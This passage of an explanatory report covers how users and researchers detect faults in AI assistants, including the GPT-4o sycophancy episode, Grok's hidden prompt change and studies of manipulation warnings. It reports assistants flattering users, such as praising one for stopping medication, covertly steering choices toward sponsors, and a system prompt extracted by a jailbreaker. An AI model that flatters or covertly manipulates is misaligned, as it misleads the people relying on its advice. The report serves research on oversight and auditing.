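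X first sent a general reply saying that it was reviewing his request and that its automated systems might have triggered temporary restrictions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X told him in January 2024, after he had gone to court, that it had restricted his account because it had wrongly associated his post with child sexual exploitation. By then it had lifted the restriction. A specific reason matters here because a critic of a surveillance law who disappears from search could easily suspect political censorship, and a vague reply gives him no grounds to drop the idea.

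Mekić represented himself, using the European procedure for small claims. According to the official summary from the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the court ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had relied on an unfair term in its conditions, broken its contract with him by shadowbanning him, and breached Articles 12 and 17 of the DSA. Article 12 requires platforms to provide a contact point that users can reach directly and quickly. Leerssen believes this was the first award of damages under the DSA.

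In a parallel case, Mekić relied on data protection law, which gives people rights to information about automated decisions that affect them. The court ordered X to explain which factors had led to the shadowban and to disclose information about "reputation scores", labels and Guano, an internal system that records moderation actions on an account. Pinsent Masons reports that X had one month to comply and faced a penalty of €4,000 for each further day. X supplied some information in August 2024, but an appeal hearing followed in March 2025.

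Techdirt objects that the DSA forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and may in effect outlaw real shadowbanning. The law exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which covers much spam but not the troll who uses misspellings. In Mekić's case, however, the account had broken no rule, and secrecy protected only X's mistake.

Dutch litigation later expanded from individual explanations to control over the feed. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, in a case about how Facebook and Instagram let people choose between recommender systems, and ordered significant changes to both apps. An account carried by PYMNTS calls it the first successful collective civil claim under the DSA in the Netherlands. Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* reports that Meta said it would appeal and argued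 that the European Commission, which has had formal proceedings open against it since May 2024, should handle the matter instead of national courts. A choice of feed may help users avoid a ranking they distrust, but it does not tell creators why their posts have disappeared from other people's feeds.

A notice does not always reassure the person who receives it or settle a dispute that began with an official denial. Instagram now has a tool called Account Status that is meant to tell people about restrictions and let them appeal. *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users who post pole dancing, a genre that often runs into rules on sexual content. In a remark quoted by the LSE, Are concluded that the tool had not made moderation more transparent and had left users feeling "scammed and gaslit". The survey covered one frequently moderated community,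 so it cannot show how Instagram's other users see the tool.

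## What have users found out about AI assistants?

Disputes over shadowbanning continue partly because platforms publish too little to settle them. The makers of AI assistants have sometimes been more open. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each acknowledged faults that users had complained about, and in several cases they explained the cause in detail. Outsiders can compare these explanations with what users had suspected, although the companies chose what to investigate and publish.

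### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, but users were soon posting examples of ChatGPT's extravagant praise. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), one Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you". Another user, quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*, complained that ChatGPT treated almost any idea as "the next big thing".

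By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, described the training and testing.

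The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the app. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified formula shows how an extra signal can do this:

Reward = main signal + w × user approval

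In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight w of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.78. If w is 1, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

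OpenAI's checks before the release had generally gone well. The company tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. If they enjoyed the flattery, that would have counted in the model's favour.

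Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B tests had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI says these staff testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, according to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers preferred it because people in the A/B tests came back more often. If that is right, people at OpenAI knew about the flaw before the public did, and users' reactions made it too embarrassing for the company to keep.

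User complaints exposed a flaw that user ratings had helped to produce. The same people could have supplied both, because someone rating a single answer soon after reading it may enjoy a compliment but find the tenth one suspicious. Averages also hide minority reactions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flattery turns 60 thumbs-down ratings into thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-up into thumbs-down. The new version gains 40 thumbs-up overall and wins the test, even if the 20 unhappy users saw it praise something dangerous. Unlike a thumbs-down, a screenshot shows what the assistant did wrong and lets other people try similar prompts.

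Some users had noticed the flattery before this update. On 18 April, one wrote that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", and Briefly's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* dates complaints to late March. OpenAI's leaders also received puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation. The emails were an early sign of trouble, but they looked like praise. The version that OpenAI restored also dated from March, so the rollback may not have removed the behaviour that people had noticed earlier.

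Users had two main theories about what caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt, which included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and compared it with the prompt after the rollback. The prompt may have contributed, since OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing it, but the company traced the problem mainly to training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, argued that the company was flattering people deliberately to keep them talking. OpenAI described the effect as unintended, but the newspaper's account lends the theory some support, because choosing the version that people return to most can produce flattery even if managers don't ask for it.

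OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, announce even subtle updates and let users choose between default personalities. One of those personalities later caused a different fault.

### How Reddit users test for flattery

The episode made sycophancy a common topic on ChatGPT forums. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members. 54,014 users wrote them between July and December 2025. The researchers read selected discussions closely and grouped what people said into themes.

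Many users recognised sycophancy by its stock phrases. Answers opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent" and ended with an offer such as "Would you like me to...". An assistant told one person that their question about React, a programming tool, showed the difference between knowing React and genuinely understanding it. Such phrases are easy to notice because they recur, but they are the least harmful part of sycophancy, since a model could drop every compliment and still agree with a bad plan.

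Deliberately bad ideas make a better test because the user already knows what a sensible adviser should say. A user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed weak business logic and found that it supported the proposals regardless of merit. Mixing in a few good ideas would improve the test, since an assistant that criticises everything is no more useful than one that praises everything. In a variation, a user posed as an irrational and hostile character, and ChatGPT accepted the character's view without question.

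Other users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, two rival assistants, and reported getting criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Some compared versions of ChatGPT from memory, which is much less reliable. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI withdrew its late-April update because it was too flattering.

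A fourth method was to look for reversed answers. One user got contradictory advice about dentistry, medicine and cars, and concluded that ChatGPT was built to agree rather than to be accurate. But chatbots can also contradict themselves by chance. To tell the difference, a user could ask the same question several times slanted one way and several times slanted the other. The assistant is probably deferring to the user if its answers follow the slant, while chance is more likely if they change regardless of it.

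The questions being compared also need comparable wording. One user recommended neutral questions after comparing two about bananas. The first mentioned feeling unwell after eating a banana and asked whether bananas were an allergen, while the second asked about their benefits and drawbacks. The first drew a more alarming answer, but only that question had asked about an allergy.

An assistant's admission of a mistake doesn't prove that it made one. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a user who argued with ChatGPT over wrong information. ChatGPT admitted a mistake only after the user had shared screenshots with Gemini to have it confirm the error. That user may well have been right, but a sycophantic assistant would also give way to someone who was wrong. Another user complained that ChatGPT answered every objection with "You're correct", even though,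 in the user's words, "I'm not always correct."

The second paper also records the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT blames its users. When one user challenged an invented fact, ChatGPT apologised and said the user had misunderstood. Both papers draw on the same posts, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Users' explanations, and users who like the praise

The Reddit users explained sycophancy in several ways. Some blamed training on human ratings. This explanation is the closest to OpenAI's account of the April update, but the researchers estimate that it came up in only about 0.05 per cent of the discussion. Others blamed the human writing that models learn from, or believed that OpenAI had chosen flattery to keep subscribers. One quoted the "match the user's vibe" instruction that Pliny had published.

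Some blamed users for the praise. One thought that everyone's conversations shaped ChatGPT's manner, so this user's own liking for affirmation had led it to irritate other people with praise. That is partly right, since OpenAI had used some people's ratings to train a model for everyone.

People also tried to reduce the flattery. They told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, hid their opinions when asking a question, or trained themselves to skip the compliments. Some switched assistants or stopped discussing personal matters with any of them.

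Others valued the affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One user compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for a therapist's acceptance of a client. Nobody measured whether these people were better off. But another user, who had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, lost all motivation after realising that the praise meant little.

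Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after the controversy. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Shortly before, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to keep a version of it running on their own computers.

These discussions are a good source of users' tests and theories but don't reliably show how common they are. Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public, and people who didn't notice flattery, like half of the participants in the *Siren Song* interviews, had no reason to post about it. The collection also begins more than two months after the April update, when people had already learned from press coverage what to look for.

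The paper's percentages are especially weak. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using 73 terms, which included "flattery" but also "letter", "press" and "conversation". They estimated how common each theme was by counting words from lists. On this measure, about 9.5 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10 per cent was positive, but counting words is not a reliable way to distinguish sincere praise from sarcasm.

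### Hidden instructions and hidden switches

Companies have investigated several other complaints and published their findings. Two of the products involved, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are assistants for programmers.

| Complaint | First reports | Company's answer | Did users have the cause right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | Confirmed the next day | Yes, someone had changed its instructions |
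| ChatGPT switched models without telling users | 27 September 2025 | Confirmed the next day | Yes about the switch, but the motive is disputed |
| Claude's answers had got worse | Early August 2025 | Confirmed by 9 September | Not if they suspected a deliberate cut |
| Codex had got worse | Mid-September 2025 | Found no single large fault on 31 October | Mostly not |
| Claude Code had got worse | Early March 2026 | Explained on 23 April | Partly: the product had changed, but not the model |

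The two quickest confirmations involved behaviour that users could document immediately. In one case, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began making unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa on Wednesday 14 May 2025. Users posted screenshots that day, and xAI responded on Thursday evening, according to CNBC Africa. The company said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) reports that someone made the change in the early hours of Wednesday, so users noticed its effects within a day.

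It was the second such incident that year. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Both cases fit the definition of algorithmic manipulation well, because a hidden instruction pushed readers towards a political view. Users were right that someone had interfered, but the public has only xAI's word for who did it and why. Kachwala (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* that, after the second incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see every change.

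In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen one model found that another was answering some of their messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September, when someone published data from the service showing that ChatGPT was sending prompts to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". He said it could switch models for a single message when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025).

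Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users would have to suspect a switch before they thought to ask. OpenAI had also mentioned such a system on 2 September, but in connection with "acute distress", which is much narrower than emotional topics in general. Users were therefore right about the switch and had good reason to call the disclosure inadequate. Some also accused OpenAI of giving them inferior models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI said the replacements handled such conversations with extra care, but Turley's statement included no data that outsiders could use to compare the models. The company later added a "Used GPT-5" note under some of the affected replies, according to a post quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

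### From overfamiliarity to goblins

A complaint can lead a company to find a fault that the user did not describe. In November 2025, people complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked them to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch.

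OpenAI became alarmed only a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others: (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5).

The company found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style usually gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because engineers reused the model's own output in training. As with the flattery in April, a reward had encouraged behavior nobody intended. Users had noticed the change in manner but could not have traced it to that reward without access to the training data.

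### Complaints that took weeks to confirm

It is harder to prove that an assistant has become less capable, because one bad answer is weak evidence. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By 9 September it had used a series of status updates, *Model output quality* (2025), to acknowledge two bugs, and on 17 September it published a full explanation of three.

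The first bug began on 5 August and sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and at its peak two days later it affected 16 per cent of requests. The other two bugs disrupted how Claude chose its next word, and one sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

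The first bug affected some users much more than others. Once one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misrouting cut Claude's success rate on some task from 80 to 40 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would fall only to 79.7 per cent, and the company would need tens of thousands of trials to distinguish that from chance. But a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would see Claude fail more than half the time, while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

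Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the company's tests missed them, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The bugs support this claim because they offer another explanation for the decline, but outsiders cannot check the claim directly.

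Complaints about Claude Code in March 2026 followed a similar course. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It told users in the app, but reversed the decision on 7 April after they objected.
- On 26 March, it changed the program to clear old reasoning when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful.
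- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between steps. Several weeks of tests had found no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop in one measure of performance.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company credited users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models themselves did not cause them. Users would have been right to suspect that the first change made Claude Code think less, but wrong to suspect that Anthropic had secretly replaced the model.

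A similar mistake affected ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI deliberately reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings and accidentally reduced it on a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. OpenAI did not say in its notes whether complaints led it to the error. One user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation* noticed that long tasks on a "Heavy" setting took 10 to 15 minutes instead of 30, and wondered whether the model was working faster or reasoning less, which could not be determined from timing alone.

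### When the decline was mostly imaginary

In autumn 2025, a growing number of programmers reported that OpenAI's Codex had become worse since around 15 September, when a new model launched. The company's staff and product figures had shown no immediate sign of this, but it assigned a team to investigate the complaints full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

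OpenAI's team did find some smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. A bug that made it switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than one session in 400. Users also thought Codex was taking longer over tasks, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. Part of the explanation may be that users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and the team recommended simpler set-ups. Individual users had real problems, but the evidence did not support their common theory that Codex was getting steadily worse.

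*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes a bug that the investigation had missed. Since a release on 1 October 2025, Codex had been deleting settings that some programs needed to find fast mathematical software or a graphics processor, so those programs switched to slower methods without warning. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. On 8 January 2026, the user sent OpenAI the cause, measurements and instructions for reproducing the bug, and the company accepted a fix the next day.

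The bug does not confirm the original theory. The complaints began before the faulty release, and the bug slowed only certain programs on certain computers without making the model less capable. But it would have convinced the people it affected that Codex had gotten worse, and OpenAI's general tests gave them no reason to think otherwise.

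## Could organised user reports reveal misaligned assistants?

The user who traced the slow-running Codex bug sent OpenAI its cause, measurements and instructions for reproducing it. Few people can do that. Most complaints about assistants are just a thumbs-down or a screenshot, and they pile up unorganised. Researchers have begun to build tools that collect these weak reports, hoping to turn them into evidence of faults that developers' tests miss.

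### The arithmetic of pooled reports

The main argument for organised user reports is scale. Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that a deployed language model handles far more conversations than its developer could simulate beforehand, so users may regularly meet failures that testing rarely produces. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gives dangerous advice in one chat in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 chats has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this failure, but if the public holds 100 million chats a day, users will meet it about 100 times a day.

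Users need not be good at noticing manipulation if there are enough of them. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the detection score for a chatbot that hid its sales pitch was 9.5 per cent. If we treat that score, for illustration, as the chance that any one user notices a manipulative answer, the chance that at least one of 50 independent users notices it is 1 − 0.905⁵⁰, or 99.3 per cent.

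Some people who notice manipulation won't report it. If only one in ten of those who notice sends a report, the chance of getting at least one report from 50 users falls to 38 per cent, and it takes about 480 users to reach 99 per cent. A popular assistant has far more users than that. The assumption that users notice independently is more doubtful. If most people take flattery for good manners, they will tend to miss it for the same reason, and adding more users will help less than the formula suggests.

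A company also has to recognise the true reports among the false ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 chats are manipulative and that users report 9.5 per cent of those, or 95 chats. Suppose they also report 2.5 per cent of the innocent chats, which is the share of people who suspected a neutral agent of a hidden motive in one of Sabour's experiments. The 99,000 innocent chats would then produce 2,475 false reports.

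Share of reports that are true = 95 ÷ (95 + 2,475) = 3.7 per cent

About one in 27 of these reports would be true. If only one chat in 10,000 were manipulative, about one report in 2,500 would be true. In everyday use, people would probably complain less often about both manipulative and non-manipulative chats, but if both rates fell by the same proportion, the share of true reports would not change.

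### Grouping and rerunning

Grouping similar reports helps because one fault tends to produce many similar complaints, while misunderstandings vary. Suppose all 95 true reports concern an insurance company that the assistant keeps promoting, and the 2,475 false ones are spread evenly over 500 subjects, or about five each. The insurer then has about 100 reports where five would be normal. In practice, false reports cluster too. A news story about hidden advertising in chatbots could prompt hundreds of complaints about good insurance advice. Investigators can therefore use a large group of reports to decide where to look, but not as proof that anything is wrong.

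Investigators can check these reports by putting the users' questions to the assistant many times in new chats and comparing the answers with a neutral standard or an earlier version of the model. If five insurers are equally suitable, an unbiased assistant should recommend each about 10 times in 50. If it recommends one of them 30 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation, although the result would not show whether anyone had paid for the bias.

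OpenAI's investigation of the goblins was similar. Once staff had a word to count, they could compare its frequency between model versions and personalities. OpenAI then compared training answers with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for answers that contained them. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it developed the same habit.

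Rerunning a conversation accurately is hard. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which an assistant with a sponsorship instruction chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at about twice the price. The replication was based on the published description, and three hidden errors each shifted a result by tens of percentage points. In one of them, the model that graded the answers used up its text allowance on reasoning and returned no verdict. As a result, the assistant seemed to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7 per cent of the time, when the original results implied about 65 per cent. An investigator who made the same error could dismiss a correct complaint.

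A user's complaint can also be right when it is made but impossible to reproduce a few months later, because models change. After fixing the errors, Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent in the original study. They think OpenAI had probably altered the model in the meantime.

### Tools that help users audit

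For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel to help people find patterns instead of isolated examples. They tried it on Perspective API, software that publishers use to score how toxic a comment is. A user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The tool uses these ratings, and other people's ratings in Perspective's training data, to predict how that user would rate a much larger collection. It then shows the topics where its predictions differ from Perspective's scores, and the user picks examples and writes a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

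In a test of IndieLabel, seventeen people without technical training found problems with Perspective that experts had already identified, as well as others that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and penalised slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable. A developer would have to choose between these views, since more reports could not show which was correct.

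IndieLabel suits software that gives each comment in a fixed collection a single score. An assistant's answers are open-ended and vary from one chat to the next, so there is no fixed collection to rate. Much of IndieLabel's evidence also consists of predictions about what a user would think, so the user needs to check them before sending a report.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *WeAudit*, a tool for auditing image generators, which are closer to assistants in this respect. They began by watching 11 people test such a system. Most did not draw on their own experiences until the researchers told them to, and some mostly tried variations on the examples they had seen. WeAudit lets users compare the results of different prompts side by side, which gives them the second answer that people at home usually lack. Users can also look at other people's findings, write structured reports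 and check one another's work.

In a three-week study, 45 users audited the image generator Stable Diffusion with WeAudit, and ten industry practitioners then reviewed the tool and the reports. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine using the tool in their own testing. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a company fixing a product because of a report. A later tool, *Vipera*, adds charts of what appears across a large set of images and suggests further things to check. In an experiment with 24 people who had auditing experience, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found that this guidance led participants to examine more prompts, images and criteria.

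Companies have also used contests. Twitter offered an early bounty for faults in its cropping software in 2021, and OpenAI later held a feedback contest for ChatGPT. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked several companies' chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference and found ways around the chatbots' safety rules. Such events are useful for finding out what a determined person can make a model do, but a victim of manipulation isn't trying to make the model misbehave and may not know they have been manipulated.

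### What companies do with user audits

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Most wanted to find problems their own teams would miss. Some also needed evidence to persuade colleagues. One said business managers took more notice of users' bad experiences than of data scientists' graphs.

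The reports were difficult to interpret. In ordinary paid labelling work, a company might discard the answers of someone who disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises a harm. Grouping similar reports has the same weakness, since the largest group is not always the most serious. Managers still wanted numbers, but one practitioner could offer only "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users who disliked a recommendation. A manager called the work distracting.

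Business interests affected which reports got attention. Eight of the 12 said that companies would put some users' complaints ahead of others. One expected a complaint from a group at a major research institute to take priority over one from a single community college user, and called the process "yelling power". Six worried about bad publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. But publicity sometimes makes a company act, as it did after the GPT-4o update, so users have good reason not to rely on a private channel.

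All 12 paid their testers, but five saw difficulties in deciding how to pay for open-ended exploration led by users. One team dropped a plan to reward good feedback because it could not define "good". Three had involved users on their own initiative, outside their official duties. The study probably gives a favourable picture of the industry, because everyone in it had already tried working with users.

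A company could let the public decide which reports matter most, but the public overlooks things too. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents invented identities and found 506 everyday situations in which agents assigned to different demographic groups made different choices. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases and asked which deserved review first. Across 8,010 comparisons, people favoured cases with broad relevance or high stakes and gave less weight to how much the agents' choices differed.

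Some participants excused biases that matched their own expectations. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, but another thought it was realistic. If many users share a stereotype, they may never report an assistant that repeats it, and may vote down reports from people who do.

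### Warnings during a chat

Other tools try to help users notice manipulation as it happens. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a dark pattern. They randomly divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Everyone used an assistant to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. The assistant was scripted to manipulate users in 10 of its 28 messages, using tactics such as flattery, a false claim to human memories or warm praise for the worse of two hotels.

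After each manipulative message, participants could follow the assistant's suggestion or reject it. They could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices that followed the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
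| Warning during the chat, written reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically reliable amount. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning. The warning that required a reply did not clearly reduce compliance, although the two warning groups did not differ reliably.

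None of the tools reliably increased flagging, and 80 per cent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. The dismissable warning therefore protected people without giving the company more reports. Some users may have seen no point in flagging a message that had already triggered a warning. Flattery was especially hard to catch through flags. Participants flagged it only 4 per cent of the time but followed the accompanying suggestion 77 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any of the five patterns.

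The dog also raised false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, it barked at about four messages per person that were scripted to be without manipulation, and it missed about one of the ten manipulative ones. Roughly a third of its warnings were false. A few of these may have been correct, but human coders found manipulation in only 2 per cent of the supposedly non-manipulative messages they checked. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't show whether the barking also put people off good advice.

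A more detailed warning had a large effect on people's beliefs. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an assistant that secretly steered them towards a harmful view, such as that they should take big risks with their money. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tool called DISARM tagged suspicious replies for this group, who could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the likely motive.

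On a scale of 0 to 100, people without the tool moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the assistant was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. People with the tool also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30.

But DISARM read a plan that the assistant wrote before each reply, naming any tactic it would use, so the tool did not have to detect the manipulation itself. A real manipulator would not provide such a plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance. AI Watchdog's classifier did better, perhaps because its definitions closely resembled the instructions that had produced the manipulation.

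Everyone in the DISARM experiment faced a manipulative assistant, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. We do not know whether such a tool would make people distrust an honest assistant. Trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, when participants had learned what the assistant was doing.

Even when they could see the tags, users challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages. They disputed its claims in 28.4 per cent and carried on without resistance in 40.5 per cent. If people complain the way they argue, many will report manipulation by saying only that the advice was wrong. A company that searches its reports for the word "manipulation" would miss these reports.

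A simpler defence, which needs no detector, is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. In the flight experiment, ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, but the rate fell to 1.0 per cent when the user began by asking for the table. A user who gets different recommendations with and without the table can also report that specific difference.

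### Chats that others cannot reproduce

Rerunning a test works best when a system gives similar answers to everyone. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that a personalised assistant has no single, stable behaviour to test. The assistant generates each answer partly at random and can adjust its tone and assumptions to the user. A test from a new account may therefore miss misleading answers that someone receives after months of conversation.

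Cha presents an argument rather than a new experiment, but gives another reason why reports may conflict. People from the same group can interpret an answer differently, and one person's view can change. A user may welcome suggestions for food from her own culture and later see them as stereotyping. Both judgments would be sincere, and the difference between them would not be evidence that the software had changed.

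An investigator could copy the user's history into a new account, much as Kaplan's team did with TikTok, but the user would have to hand over her conversations. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82 per cent of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. If an assistant manipulated someone over an illness or a divorce, the conversations may be strong evidence, but she may not want a stranger to read them. The company could run the test itself with her permission, but outsiders would then have to trust its account of the result.

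Reporting is also often unpaid work. Cha warns that the burden could fall mainly on minority users, who would have to keep explaining what harms them and disclose more about themselves in the process. Park and colleagues add that auditors may have to read or invent disturbing material. Payment would help, but paying people for every report would also encourage them to send weak ones.

Organised groups could flood the system with false reports. In the insurance example, 200 people who agreed to complain about an innocent rival would create a group twice as large as the real one. The Chinese fan clubs show that thousands of people will follow instructions to influence an algorithm. Rerunning would expose a false claim about an assistant that treats everyone alike, but it works less well for a personalised one, because a true report may also fail to reproduce.

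Users will rarely report a fault they enjoy. Some participants in Shi's interviews preferred the flattering answer even after recognising the flattery, and approval from users helped the sycophantic GPT-4o update pass its tests. A company can partly correct for this by asking a random sample of users about particular answers instead of waiting for complaints.

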